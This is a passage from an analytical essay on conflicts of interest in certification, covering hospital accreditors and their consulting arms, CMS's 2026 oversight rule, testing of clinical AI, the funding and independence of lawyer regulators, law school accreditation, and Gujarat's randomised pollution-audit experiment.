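Joint Commission Resources, a nonprofit affiliate set up in 1986, sells hospitals what GAO calls "consultative technical assistance". Accreditors' consultants typically run mock inspections and write up the results, review a hospital's policies, train its staff and help it fix weak areas. A hospital can therefore pay one part of an organisation to prepare it for an inspection by another part.

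The two organisations were closely connected. Credentialing Resource Center's *Stark* reports that nine of the affiliate's 17 directors also sat on the Joint Commission's board. The affiliate ran the Joint Commission's publications and educational activities, and the Joint Commission gave it support services and some management oversight. CMS had no oversight of the affiliate.

The Joint Commission and its affiliate relied on an internal firewall to keep advice from influencing inspections. Among other things, it was meant to stop the affiliate from telling the Joint Commission which hospitals were its clients. Credentialing Resource Center's *GAO wants continued monitoring of Joint Commission/JCR firewall* reports that the two organisations began strengthening the firewall in 2003, for instance by checking compliance more closely. Pete Stark, a congressman and longtime critic of the Joint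 Commission, was among those who asked GAO to investigate.

GAO read the conflict-of-interest policies and financial documents, and interviewed staff and board members of both organisations, as well as the affiliate's clients and CMS officials. *Federal agency satisfied with association firewall* reports that GAO concluded the two organisations had made progress in preventing improper sharing of information about particular hospitals, but that monitoring should continue.

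Documents and interviews can show what the rules are and whether staff understand them, but not whether hospitals that bought advice got easier inspections. To find that out, someone would have to match the affiliate's client list with the accreditor's inspection results, and then with what state inspectors found at the same hospitals. Even then, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because a hospital that knows it has problems may be more likely to buy advice.

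A firewall also leaves the financial incentive in place. An inspector who does not know which hospitals are clients cannot favour them individually, but the organisation's leaders know that the affiliate sells to accredited hospitals, and a reputation for harsh inspections could drive customers away from both businesses. CMS later made the related point that the conflict may affect the final accreditation decision rather than the details of the inspection.

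### How often accreditors miss serious problems

State inspectors sometimes visit a hospital after its accreditor does, to check whether the accreditor missed anything. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) used these visits to evaluate the Joint Commission's inspections. According to *Government report finds fault with Joint Commission* (Adams, 2004), state inspectors found problems at 157 of 500 accredited hospitals between 2000 and 2002, and the Joint Commission had missed problems at 123 of them. The Joint Commission called the study misleading.

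CMS measures the same thing with a "disparity rate":

disparity rate = inspections in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all state follow-up inspections

A serious deficiency, which CMS calls "condition-level", substantially limits a hospital's ability to provide adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. Missing one such deficiency is enough for an inspection to count towards the rate. By this formula, GAO's figures give a rate of about 25 per cent (123 ÷ 500). Among only the hospitals that had serious deficiencies, the Joint Commission missed at least one at 78 per cent (123 ÷ 157).

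CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), the final version of its 2024 proposed rule, gives average rates for all approved accreditors in fiscal year 2019 and the change since 2018.

| Type of facility | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 47% | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 38% | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 41% | 46% |
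| Outpatient surgical centres | 41% | 34% |
| Hospices | 16% | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 19% | 8% |

These high rates do not show that advice caused the misses. They combine accreditors that sell advice with accreditors that don't. A hospital's condition can change between two visits, and two inspectors may disagree about the same ward. The low rate for home health agencies may only mean that there is less to inspect. The figures are also old, because CMS suspended the follow-up inspections during the pandemic and did not resume them.

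Patients at privately accredited hospitals do not clearly fare worse than patients at hospitals inspected by the state. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared the two groups. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6 per cent at state-inspected hospitals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because hospitals choose their inspector, the study does not show what would happen if the state inspected all of them. Still, it gives little support to the idea that client-paid inspection does great harm, or that hospitals get much for their fees.

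### The 2024 proposal

In September 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Joint Commission had let hospitals keep their accreditation after serious problems came to light. The newspaper also raised the possible conflict between accreditation and consulting. CMS began an investigation and in December 2018 asked for public comments. In about half of the 128 replies, the commenters saw no conflict. Those replies came mainly from accreditors and from facilities that bought their advice. The other half came from individuals, provider associations, medical advocacy groups and one accreditor.

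CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflict of Interest* (2024), published that February, proposed to bar an accreditor from selling advice to a facility it accredits:

- before the first inspection, from the day the facility signs a contract until it has completed any corrections
- in the 12 months before each later inspection
- in response to a complaint that the accreditor has received about the facility

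For example, if an accreditor finished an inspection on 1 June 2025 and the next was due by 2 June 2028, it could sell the hospital advice only until 2 June 2027. It could also sell advice after a state investigation of a complaint found serious deficiencies. Facilities could hire other consultants, including a rival accreditor, at any time.

CMS also wanted accreditors to report regularly on the advice they sold, write down their firewall rules, and submit a yearly declaration from each inspector of any interest in the facilities they accredit. An accreditor's owners and staff would not be allowed to take part in inspecting a facility if they had an interest in it or had had one in the past two years. CMS had recently found two inspectors who also worked for a facility that their accreditor was inspecting. One of them held an administrative post, and in that case the accreditor had not told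 CMS. An accreditor that broke the consulting limits could lose its approval.

Many accreditors' board members run hospitals that the accreditor inspects. CMS acknowledged this and asked for comments on whether it was a conflict of interest, but did not propose to forbid it.

### Objections from accreditors and hospitals

Opponents argued that CMS would cut off help when hospitals needed it most. They said that accreditors understand their own standards better than anyone, and that a hospital preparing for an inspection wants to know what the inspectors will expect. CMS replied that the best time for advice is soon after an inspection, when the findings are fresh and the hospital has time to make lasting changes, while last-minute coaching tends to produce quick fixes. One accreditor wrote that hundreds of its clients succeed every year even though it sells no consulting.

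Another commenter said that many organisations choose an accreditor instead of the state because of the education it offers. If that is right, some accreditors are competing on how well they prepare their clients to pass, which is close to the problem CMS was trying to fix.

Several commenters defended firewalls. One, presumably the Joint Commission, told CMS that GAO had reviewed its firewall policies and had no concerns about them. Another suggested that inspections might improve if inspectors knew which problems the consultants had found, because they could check whether the hospital had fixed them. This is a fair point, and it shows that firewalls have a drawback. CMS answered that it wanted firewalls too, but that they were not enough on their own.

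CMS had said that barring accreditors from advising a facility before its first inspection would reveal the facility's true starting condition. Critics also pointed out that a facility could still hire an outside consultant and arrive just as well coached. CMS replied that outside consultants have no conflict of interest and that it has no authority over them. This supports the ban as a way to prevent conflicts of interest, but doesn't explain how it would reveal starting conditions. Others questioned whether CMS had the legal authority to regulate accreditors' business at all.

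The American Hospital Association supported making Medicare's conditions the minimum standard for accreditors. But it wanted hospitals to keep a few "black-out" dates on which inspectors would not come, and to receive notice on the morning of a visit (AHA, 2024).

### What CMS adopted in 2026

CMS finalised the rule on 16 June 2026, and it takes effect on 16 June 2027. The final rule keeps the limits on paid advice but narrows them. CMS added a definition of consulting, based on a commenter's suggestion, that covers mock inspections, help with plans to correct deficiencies, and preparation for a specific inspection. Accreditors can still offer general education, such as a workshop on infection control that is open to anyone. The limits apply to each facility separately, so advice to one hospital doesn't affect others in the same chain.

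CMS also softened the declaration requirement. Accreditors must collect declarations from inspectors but only have to hand them over on request or when applying for approval. CMS does not plan to publish the declarations or the reports on consulting, so patients will still have no easy way to learn whether a hospital's inspector also sold it advice.

The new limits are weaker than the ones on auditors, who may never sell certain services to a client. An accreditor can sell advice for two of every three years. In the invented example from the first section, losing a third of the $300,000 in yearly advisory income would cut the gain from a false pass from $480,000 to $360,000, which is still more than the expected penalty of $250,000. A hospital could also buy the same amount of advice in two years instead of three, and the limit would then hardly change the incentive.

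Accreditors can sell advice immediately after an inspection, when the hospital has just received a list of its faults. Commenters had worried that an accreditor might exaggerate deficiencies to make its consultants look more useful, and one wanted to ban paid advice after an inspection for this reason. The rule does prevent an accreditor from running a paid rehearsal shortly before the real inspection, which is probably the most blatant conflict of interest.

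CMS also changed how it checks accreditors (CMS, 2026). State teams will now watch accreditors' inspectors at work, an approach that CMS had tested since 2018 and the hospital association supported. This spares hospitals a second inspection and lets both teams see the same conditions, but inspectors may be more careful than usual when they know someone is watching. Accreditors that perform poorly will have to publish a plan to improve.

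Accreditors may not have to change much. ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), one approved accreditor's response, says the rule contains very little that CMS had not already told accreditors. But CMS's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026) projects a significant economic effect on about four small accreditors.

### Specialty boards and recurring fees

A hospital accreditor that is too strict may lose clients. Specialty boards face less of this pressure, because a doctor who needs a certificate usually has few alternatives. Critics complain that the boards demand too much and charge for it.

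The American Board of Internal Medicine, the largest specialty board, used to certify doctors for life. Certificates issued since 1990 expire, so newer doctors must keep passing assessments and paying fees to stay certified. The board expanded these requirements in 2014 and doctors revolted. In February 2015 it apologised and suspended some of the requirements. Cardiologists and other doctors founded a cheaper rival board that year, but not every hospital accepts its certificates.

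The boards earn a lot from fees. Drolet and Tandon (2017), in *Fees for Certification and Finances of Medical Specialty Boards*, found that the 24 main boards took in $263 million in 2013 and spent $239 million, and that their combined net assets had grown from $237 million to $635 million in ten years. A board that earns money from each new requirement is not the best judge of whether doctors need it, though a surplus does not prove that the requirements are unnecessary.

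Because older doctors kept their lifetime certificates, researchers could compare them with slightly younger colleagues who had to recertify. Gray and colleagues (2014), in JAMA, found that the requirement made no difference to how often patients went to hospital for conditions that good outpatient care can prevent. Costs grew about 2.5 per cent less among patients of the doctors who had to recertify. Hayes and colleagues (2014), in the same issue, compared 105 doctors at hospitals for military veterans and found no significant difference on ten measures of care. Later work by Gray and others found that doctors who kept up their certification did slightly better on measures such as recommended tests for diabetics, but conscientious doctors may be more likely to recertify. Gray worked for the internal medicine board, so some of this research came from the organisation that sells the certification.

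There is better evidence that doctors who score well on the first certifying exam provide better care. The case for making doctors repeat the process every few years at their own expense is considerably weaker.

### Who should test clinical AI?

Hospitals now use AI to flag patients who are deteriorating, read scans and draft notes, and they have good reason to want it tested independently. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

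Few hospitals can run such a test. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which began in 2021 and later became a nonprofit, proposed to do it for them. Its members include Microsoft, Google, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Duke, and many smaller companies and hospitals. Several of its leaders set out the plan in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, JAMA, December 2023). Laboratories would test a developer's model on patient data the developer had not seen, check how it performed for different groups of patients, and publish the results. Large hospital systems would be natural hosts because they have the records and the staff.

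But many of those systems also build AI or invest in companies that do. Mayo has a business that helps developers build and test their products, and the head of that business, John Halamka, chaired CHAI's board. A start-up might have to show its model to a laboratory whose owner sells a competing one. In 2024 Republican members of Congress, including Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a doctor from Iowa, objected that big companies and hospitals would certify their competitors' products, and suggested that this was an attempt at regulatory capture.

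Payment by clients, the Joint Commission's problem, makes a certifier too lenient, but a certifier that competes with the applicant has a reason to be too strict or slow. Delay alone might be enough, since a start-up can run out of money while it waits for a result. A laboratory could also be too lenient with a partner's product. CHAI's supporters can reply that somebody has to supply the patient data, and that a panel without large hospitals or developers would know much less about how these systems fail.

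CHAI's draft rules, published in October 2024, required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure helps buyers interpret a good result, but it does little for a start-up whose product gets a bad result from a competitor's laboratory. A stronger rule would bar a laboratory from testing products that compete with its owner's.

The plan also lost much of its government backing. Two federal officials had helped write the JAMA paper, one from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and one from the office that oversees health records technology. Both were non-voting members of CHAI's board until 2024. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the health department, publicly distanced the department from CHAI. By then CHAI had moved away from the word "laboratories" and was putting more effort into guidance for hospitals.

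### What AI certificates cover

In June 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission announced a partnership, and in September they published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It recommends that hospitals:

- set up policies and a governance structure for AI
- protect patients' privacy and tell them when AI is involved
- secure the data
- monitor how well tools perform after installation
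- report safety problems confidentially
- assess risks and bias
- train staff

Detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate were to follow. The guidance is not a condition of accreditation, so a hospital can ignore it and still qualify for Medicare.

At the end of 2025 the certificate was still a plan, but other schemes were already open. The Joint Commission had certified hospitals since 2024 for how they handle patient data used for purposes other than treatment, including developing AI. URAC, another nonprofit accreditor, launched an accreditation in 2025 for organisations that develop or use AI in healthcare. In both schemes, the organisation being examined pays.

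Like Workday's certificate, these schemes cover how an organisation manages AI or data, so a hospital with excellent policies could still have bought a poor sepsis model. The FDA reviews individual products that count as medical devices, and manufacturers' fees cover part of the cost. Its authorisation is closer to a licence than a certificate, and many hospital tools, such as software that drafts notes, generally don't need it.

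The Joint Commission could write the guidance on AI, sell hospitals help with it through its affiliate and then certify the result. The 2026 rule might not prevent this, because CMS designed its limits for inspections that count towards Medicare, and a voluntary AI certificate would not count. However, CMS told one accreditor that selling even marketing advice to hospitals it accredits for Medicare would create a conflict of interest, so it may take a broad view of such conflicts.

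## Law: professional control, compulsory fees and political pressure

American lawyers, unlike hospitals that can switch accreditors, cannot choose the body that disciplines them and must pay its annual fee to keep their licences. A single lawyer therefore cannot put much financial pressure on the regulator. But lawyers as a group may still run it, and politicians may decide how much it can charge.

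### How lawyers get and keep a licence

The highest court in each state decides who may practise law there. A board of bar examiners usually runs the bar exam for the court and checks applicants' character. Most states also expect a degree from a law school accredited by the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers. Once admitted, lawyers pay a yearly fee, which funds the staff who investigate complaints and prosecute serious ones. The court makes the final decision on whether to suspend or disbar a lawyer.

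In about 30 states, lawyers must also belong to a unified or "integrated" bar, which may both discipline them and represent their interests. Elsewhere, bar associations are voluntary and a separate body handles discipline, much as state medical boards discipline doctors but do not represent them.

A unified bar has to serve lawyers and also protect the public from them. The State Bar of California, founded in 1927, did both jobs for 90 years. Its first board had 15 members, all elected, according to a history by the State Bar of California (2002). Lawyers elected them, so a candidate who supported higher bar fees and tougher discipline would presumably have struggled to win.

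For decades, volunteers from local bar associations did most of the work of disciplining California lawyers. According to the California Supreme Court's *In re Attorney Discipline System* (1998), a large backlog of cases had built up by the mid-1980s, and newspapers exposed the system's failures. In 1986 the Legislature appointed a monitor, Robert Fellmeth. The backlog had fallen from nearly 4,000 cases to about 1,500 by the time the Legislature took up his reforms, and the new law created a professional State Bar Court. Overworked volunteers may have contributed more to the backlog than lawyers protecting one another, but fixing it took outside pressure.

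### What compulsory fees may pay for

The State Bar also lobbied the Legislature and held an annual conference that passed political resolutions. In 1982, 21 of its members sued to stop it from spending their fees this way, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990). The lawyers objected to lobbying on subjects including armour-piercing ammunition and air pollution, and to resolutions that endorsed gun control and a freeze on nuclear weapons.

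California's Supreme Court had ruled that the State Bar was a government agency and could spend its fees on anything within its legal powers. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It noted that the State Bar got most of its money from lawyers, not the Legislature, that all its members were lawyers, and that it mostly advised the state court, which made the final decisions. The justices compared the State Bar to a trade union. Workers who benefit from a union's bargaining could be made to pay for that bargaining, but not for the union's political causes.

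A state may therefore require lawyers to join a bar and pay its fees. But if a lawyer objects, the bar may spend that lawyer's fees only on regulating the profession or improving legal services. This clearly allows spending on discipline and ethics codes and clearly rules out a campaign for gun control. The justices admitted that many cases in between would be hard to judge. In 2018 the Court overruled the union precedent on which *Keller* relied, but it has not overruled *Keller*.

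The dispute in California continued after the decision. The State Bar could still use money from willing members to take political positions, and its critics still thought a regulator should not take any such positions. According to the Daily Journal, the critics had helped elect two governors, George Deukmejian and his successor, Pete Wilson.

### The veto of 1997

Congress gave the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, a lasting power to collect its levy. The State Bar's power to charge most of its fee expired regularly, and the Legislature and the governor had to agree on a new bill each time to renew it. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, state law also required the Bar to submit its budget to the Legislature with each of these bills.

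On 11 October 1997 Wilson vetoed a bill that would have let the State Bar charge each lawyer $458 a year for 1998 and 1999. The California Bar Journal's *Wilson vetoes fee bill; bar moves to secure funding* (1997) reports that he thought the fee too high and the State Bar too political. He wrote that the State Bar had done its best to vindicate the members who called it "bloated, arrogant, oblivious and unresponsive".

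Older laws still allowed a fee of $77. Of this, $40 went to a fund for clients whose lawyers had stolen from them, $10 to buildings and only $27 to discipline. California had about 130,000 practising lawyers, so the vetoed $458 fee would have raised almost $60 million a year. The $27 for discipline raised about $3.5 million. The State Bar asked lawyers to pay the rest voluntarily, but this did not make up the shortfall.

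The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that during the negotiations the State Bar agreed to most of the changes in Wilson's veto message, including limits on lobbying, and that he then also asked for the power to appoint nearly all of its governors. In June 1998 the State Bar asked the California Supreme Court for an emergency fee. *High Court Rejects Plea to Keep State Bar Afloat* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) reports that the court refused and urged the politicians to settle the matter, and that two days later the State Bar laid off about 500 people, some 80 per cent of its staff.

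The office that investigates and prosecutes lawyers shrank from 283 employees to 20. It stopped work on 4,459 open investigations and closed its complaints hotline. By the end of September it had received another 2,097 written complaints. The Los Angeles Times' *State Bar's Loss Is Now Public's* describes one stalled complaint, which accused Thomas Girardi, one of the state's most successful trial lawyers, of not telling clients how much money he had received in 20 settlements. The California Supreme Court disbarred Girardi in 2022, and a federal jury convicted him of defrauding clients in 2024.

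The State Bar later disclosed that it had received 205 complaints about Girardi over four decades. It was fully funded for most of that time, so the veto alone does not explain his long career. An investigation that the Bar commissioned found that he had cultivated its staff with gifts and other favours.

In December 1998 the California Supreme Court changed its mind and stepped in. It ordered each active lawyer to pay $173 on top of the $77 and appointed a retired judge, Elwood Lui, to make sure that the State Bar spent the money only on discipline. Wilson's lawyer had argued that a court-ordered fee "would undo the governor's veto", according to the State Bar of California. The court answered that the state constitution gave it power over lawyers' discipline, including the power to fund it. It also reasoned that the fee was not a tax, because only lawyers would pay it and it would not exceed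 the reasonable cost of disciplining them.

The rescue funding came more than five months after the layoffs and covered only about 65 per cent of the normal budget for disciplinary work. A new governor, Gray Davis, signed an ordinary fee bill in September 1999.

The State Bar's critics wanted to change its lobbying, size and leadership. The court noted that they had not been attacking its disciplinary system. But the State Bar estimated that discipline took up about 70 per cent of its budget (Beitiks, *Future of the State Bar back where it started in 1927*), so a governor could not cut off money for lobbying without also cutting off money for investigations. Clients with dishonest lawyers suffered much of the harm from a dispute that had little to do with them.

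### Splitting off the trade association

In 2016 legislators again passed no fee bill, after arguing about reforms to the State Bar until the last hours of their session, according to Above the Law's *A Sea Change For The State Bar In Sacramento*. This time the California Supreme Court ordered a temporary fee before the money ran out, and again put Lui in charge of it. The court declined to fund some of the State Bar's other activities, including its evaluations of candidates for judgeships, Courthouse News reported.

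The following year the state Senate and the chief justice, Tani Cantil-Sakauye, accepted the Assembly's view that the State Bar would regulate better if it stopped representing lawyers. A 2017 law moved the State Bar's sections, groups for lawyers in particular fields, into a new voluntary body, the California Lawyers Association. Lawyers also stopped electing the State Bar's board, which now has 13 members, seven of whom must be lawyers. The California Supreme Court appoints five members, the governor four and legislative leaders four.

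The split removed the lobbying that had provoked Wilson, and it made the board less dependent on lawyers' votes, but it did not address the fee bill. In a news release quoted by the Daily Journal, the State Bar warned that the discipline fund would become insolvent without a fee increase in 2025.

Requiring the State Bar to seek approval for its fees has some merit. The California State Auditor (2019) reviewed its proposed increases and found that the State Bar could reduce or delay some of them. Much of the new licensing fee was based on hiring 58 people whom the State Bar might not need, and a one-off charge for technology and building work was higher than necessary. Lawyers cannot refuse to pay, and they probably pass some of the cost on to clients, so somebody outside the organisation should check the amount, though they don't need the power to block all of its funding.

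### England and Wales

England and Wales also separated regulation from representation, a decade before California. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, used to handle complaints against them and had a poor reputation for it. In 2004 a government-commissioned review by David Clementi recommended separating the two jobs. The Legal Services Act 2007 required the professional bodies to keep their regulatory work independent. The Solicitors Regulation Authority now regulates solicitors, the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, and a separate ombudsman deals with complaints about poor service.

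Above them, the Act created the Legal Services Board, an oversight board whose chair and most of whose members must be non-lawyers. It can fine the professional bodies or order them to act. Lawyers pay for the whole system. Solicitors and barristers pay annual practising fees, which the board must approve, and the board covers its own costs through a levy on the professional bodies and regulators.

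No politician has to renew the power to charge these fees, so nobody could repeat Wilson's veto without changing the law. The government still has influence, because the Lord Chancellor, a minister, appoints the oversight board's members and must consent to its levy rules. A hostile minister would find it easier to appoint sympathetic board members than to cut off the money.

The regulators are less separate from the profession than they appear. Legally, the Law Society and the Bar Council remain the "approved regulators" and delegate the work. Part of the practising fee still pays for some of the Law Society's other activities, within limits set by the Act. In 2013 the oversight board found that the Bar Council had improperly influenced its regulatory arm over the "cab-rank rule", which governs when barristers must accept a client. The Solicitors Regulation Authority became a separate company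 in 2021, but the Law Society is still its only member. The Bar Standards Board is not a separate legal entity.

Independence has also not guaranteed good regulation. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. A review for the oversight board concluded a year later that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had not acted adequately or effectively. The SRA had failed to notice, or to act on, what it could have found, and the review did not have to show that solicitors had put pressure on the regulator. The oversight board did have the power to investigate the SRA and publish the result.

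### When a profession polices its competitors

Professional control can also make a regulator too strict with outsiders. The best-known American case involved North Carolina's dental board. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by dentists. Dentists complained to the board that non-dentists were offering tooth whitening at lower prices. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The board nevertheless sent at least 47 official letters telling the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the whiteners left the market.

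The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the board of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to join forces to shut others out. The board replied that it was a state agency, and states are generally immune. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six of the nine justices sided with the FTC. When active members of a profession control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if it is carrying out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must:

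- review the substance of the board's decision
- have the power to veto or change it
- actually make a decision, since an unused power to intervene is not enough
- not work in the same market

The majority worried that people in the dentists' position would confuse their own interests with the public's. It did not claim that the dentists had acted in bad faith.

Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency, antitrust law does not apply to state agencies, and "that is the end of the matter", as Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine* quotes him. He also warned that it would be hard to tell which boards the new test covered. There is also a practical argument for his position, since practising dentists know which procedures are dangerous and a board without them might miss real risks. But most of the complaints about whitening were about price, and few mentioned harm to customers.

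Lawyers have done similar things. In 1975 the Supreme Court struck down a schedule of minimum fees that a county bar association in Virginia had published and the state bar had helped enforce. A couple buying a house had found no lawyer who would check the title for less than the minimum.

If a regulator is designed to keep the government out, the profession may use it to raise prices or go easy on its own members. But giving the government a role means that a governor may shut down discipline because he dislikes a resolution about nuclear weapons. California's history supports both concerns, since legislators helped repair its disciplinary system in the 1980s and then let it collapse in the 1990s.

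However, the two dangers call for different kinds of control. The supervision the Supreme Court described applies to particular decisions, so a supervisor can overturn an order against tooth whiteners without touching the dental board's budget. Wilson's veto, by contrast, took away the money for every investigation, good or bad, and corrected no decision. A state could guarantee a regulator's basic funding and still let somebody overrule its decisions. The main risk is that the supervisor might overrule a decision to protect a friend. Judges are a natural choice to supervise lawyers' discipline because they understand the profession and no longer compete for clients, but in many states they have to win elections.

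### The dispute over law school accreditation

A council within the American Bar Association (ABA) has accredited law schools since 1923 and now oversees nearly 200. State supreme courts rely on it to decide whose graduates may take the bar exam. The federal Education Department also recognises it, so its accreditation can give a school access to federal student loans. The state courts' reliance matters more, because most law schools belong to universities that have another accreditor. A council representative said in September 2026 that only five schools needed the ABA for access to the loans.

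In 1995 the Justice Department sued the ABA, alleging that law professors and deans had used accreditation to improve their own pay and working conditions. To reduce academics' control, the settlement gave the ABA's policymaking assembly, the House of Delegates, the final decision on some accreditation matters. This increased the legal profession's influence, and the Education Department then objected that federal law requires an accreditor to be "separate and independent" from any related trade association.

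The current dispute began with the council's Standard 206, which required law schools to show a commitment to diversity. The council suspended the standard in February 2025, under pressure from the new Trump administration. In April, President Trump called the requirement unlawful in an executive order and told the education secretary to consider ending the council's recognition.

Several states acted first, starting with Texas. In January 2026 its Supreme Court took back the power to approve law schools, which it had given to the ABA in 1983. Texas Public Radio's *Texas becomes first state to end American Bar Association oversight* (2026) reports that two FTC officials supported the change, arguing that the ABA had a monopoly that made legal education more expensive. Deans of eight of the state's ten ABA-accredited schools had opposed it because they feared higher costs and more trouble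 for graduates who wanted to work outside Texas. The court promised to keep approving existing schools that met simple, "ideologically neutral" criteria.

Florida's Supreme Court followed nine days later, voting five to one to open the way for other accreditors alongside the ABA. Governor Ron DeSantis had called the ABA a partisan left-wing organisation, according to WLRN's *Florida Supreme Court opens doors to new law school accreditors* (2026). The ABA said it was nonpartisan and that the council worked separately from the rest of the organisation.

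The ABA also has critics outside politics. Texas Public Radio's *Texas dropped ABA law school accreditation after 4 decades* (2026) describes Nelson Locke, who graduated at 61 from an online law school without ABA accreditation and spent three years trying to join the Texas bar without taking its exam. He and others think the ABA keeps out cheaper and more flexible schools. Arizona's Supreme Court also said it wanted more affordable degrees, as well as more lawyers per head, when it approved the state's first law school without ABA accreditation in October (Cueto's *Arizona Court Approves State's First Non-ABA Law School*, 2026). Tennessee's Supreme Court kept the ABA as its law school accreditor that month but said it was open to alternatives (Cueto's *Tenn. High Court Keeps ABA As Law School Accreditor*, 2026).

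In August 2026, Education Department staff recommended that the department stop recognising the council. They found that it failed more than two dozen criteria, including independence from the ABA. For example, according to the U.S. Department of Education (2026), the council had not supplied the approved changes that would let it adopt its own bylaws without the ABA's permission. Other critics pointed out that a section of the ABA elects the council's members.

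The council answered that it can overrule the House of Delegates. The delegates voted in August to keep the diversity standard, but the council repealed it on 8 September by ten votes to six. Jay Greene, who chairs the federal panel that advises on accreditors, was not fully satisfied. In Higher Ed Dive's *Federal advisory panel dodges decision on ABA’s accreditation arm*, he objects that the council must still wait for the delegates' opinion before overriding it.

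The repeal is decent evidence that the ABA does not control the council, but not that the council is free from the government. The council's chair, Melissa Hart, said the repeal was necessary to preserve recognition by the department and a growing number of state courts. One member, David Brennen, opposed the repeal at first. Law360's *ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard* (2026) reports that he still disagreed with those who called the standard political, but voted to drop it so that the council could remain the national accreditor.

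The council's defenders mainly argue that one national accreditor lets lawyers move between states. If each court chose its own, a degree that counts in Ohio might not count in Texas. They also doubt that the review is fair. Daniel Thies, a former chair of the council, told the panel that Trump's order suggested the result "may be preordained". The New York State Bar Association complains in *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education* that critics confuse the ABA's policy positions with the council's work. The administration replies that a monopoly invites abuse. David Barker, an assistant education secretary, said that without competition accreditors "feel free to inject their own political preferences", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department takes first step to strip ABA of accreditation authority*.

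The ABA lobbies for lawyers and takes political positions, so an accreditor fully separate from it would be easier to trust. But if the government had sincerely wanted more independence, it could have asked for new bylaws and separate elections without first announcing which standard it wanted removed.

The complaint about monopoly is stronger when it concerns money. The council required full-time professors to teach nearly all first-year classes, which creates jobs for them. In October the Justice Department threatened an antitrust investigation unless the council changed the rule, and the next month the council voted to drop it, according to Higher Ed Dive's *ABA accreditation arm moves to nix full-time faculty standard for first-year classes*. The council had been considering the change before the threat. Faculty leaders at the University of Colorado's law school defended the rule, saying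 full-time teachers are more available to students and better at designing courses. The dean of Syracuse's law school wanted more freedom to hire sitting judges. The professors may be right about teaching quality, but like North Carolina's dentists they have a financial interest in the rule.

The federal panel split eight to eight in September between recommending an end to recognition and recommending a year of extra oversight, and left the decision to an education under secretary. He had not announced a decision by 4 December, when *Some Law Schools Avoid Budget 'Death Knell' In ABA Fight* (Cueto, 2026) reported that three of the five schools at risk of losing federal loans had found another accreditor.

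## Pollution audits and credit ratings: changing who pays the certifier

The limits on advice in accounting and medicine still let clients choose and pay their certifiers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed both. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of a group of factories and paid those auditors from a central fund. The auditors reported much more honestly, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

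### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with official inspections, ordered plants that might pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent their report to the plant and the board.

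The court had added safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

These safeguards did not work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly used them. Compulsory rotation didn't solve the problem, because an audit firm that had to give up a plant after three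 years needed new clients, and a reputation for easy reports would attract them.

### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
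- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Under the second-year scheme, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

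The researchers raised the money themselves and the plants paid nothing into the fund, so this was not quite fee pooling. A permanent scheme would have to charge somebody, and plants that pay into a fund may want some control over it.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

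### False reports and actual pollution

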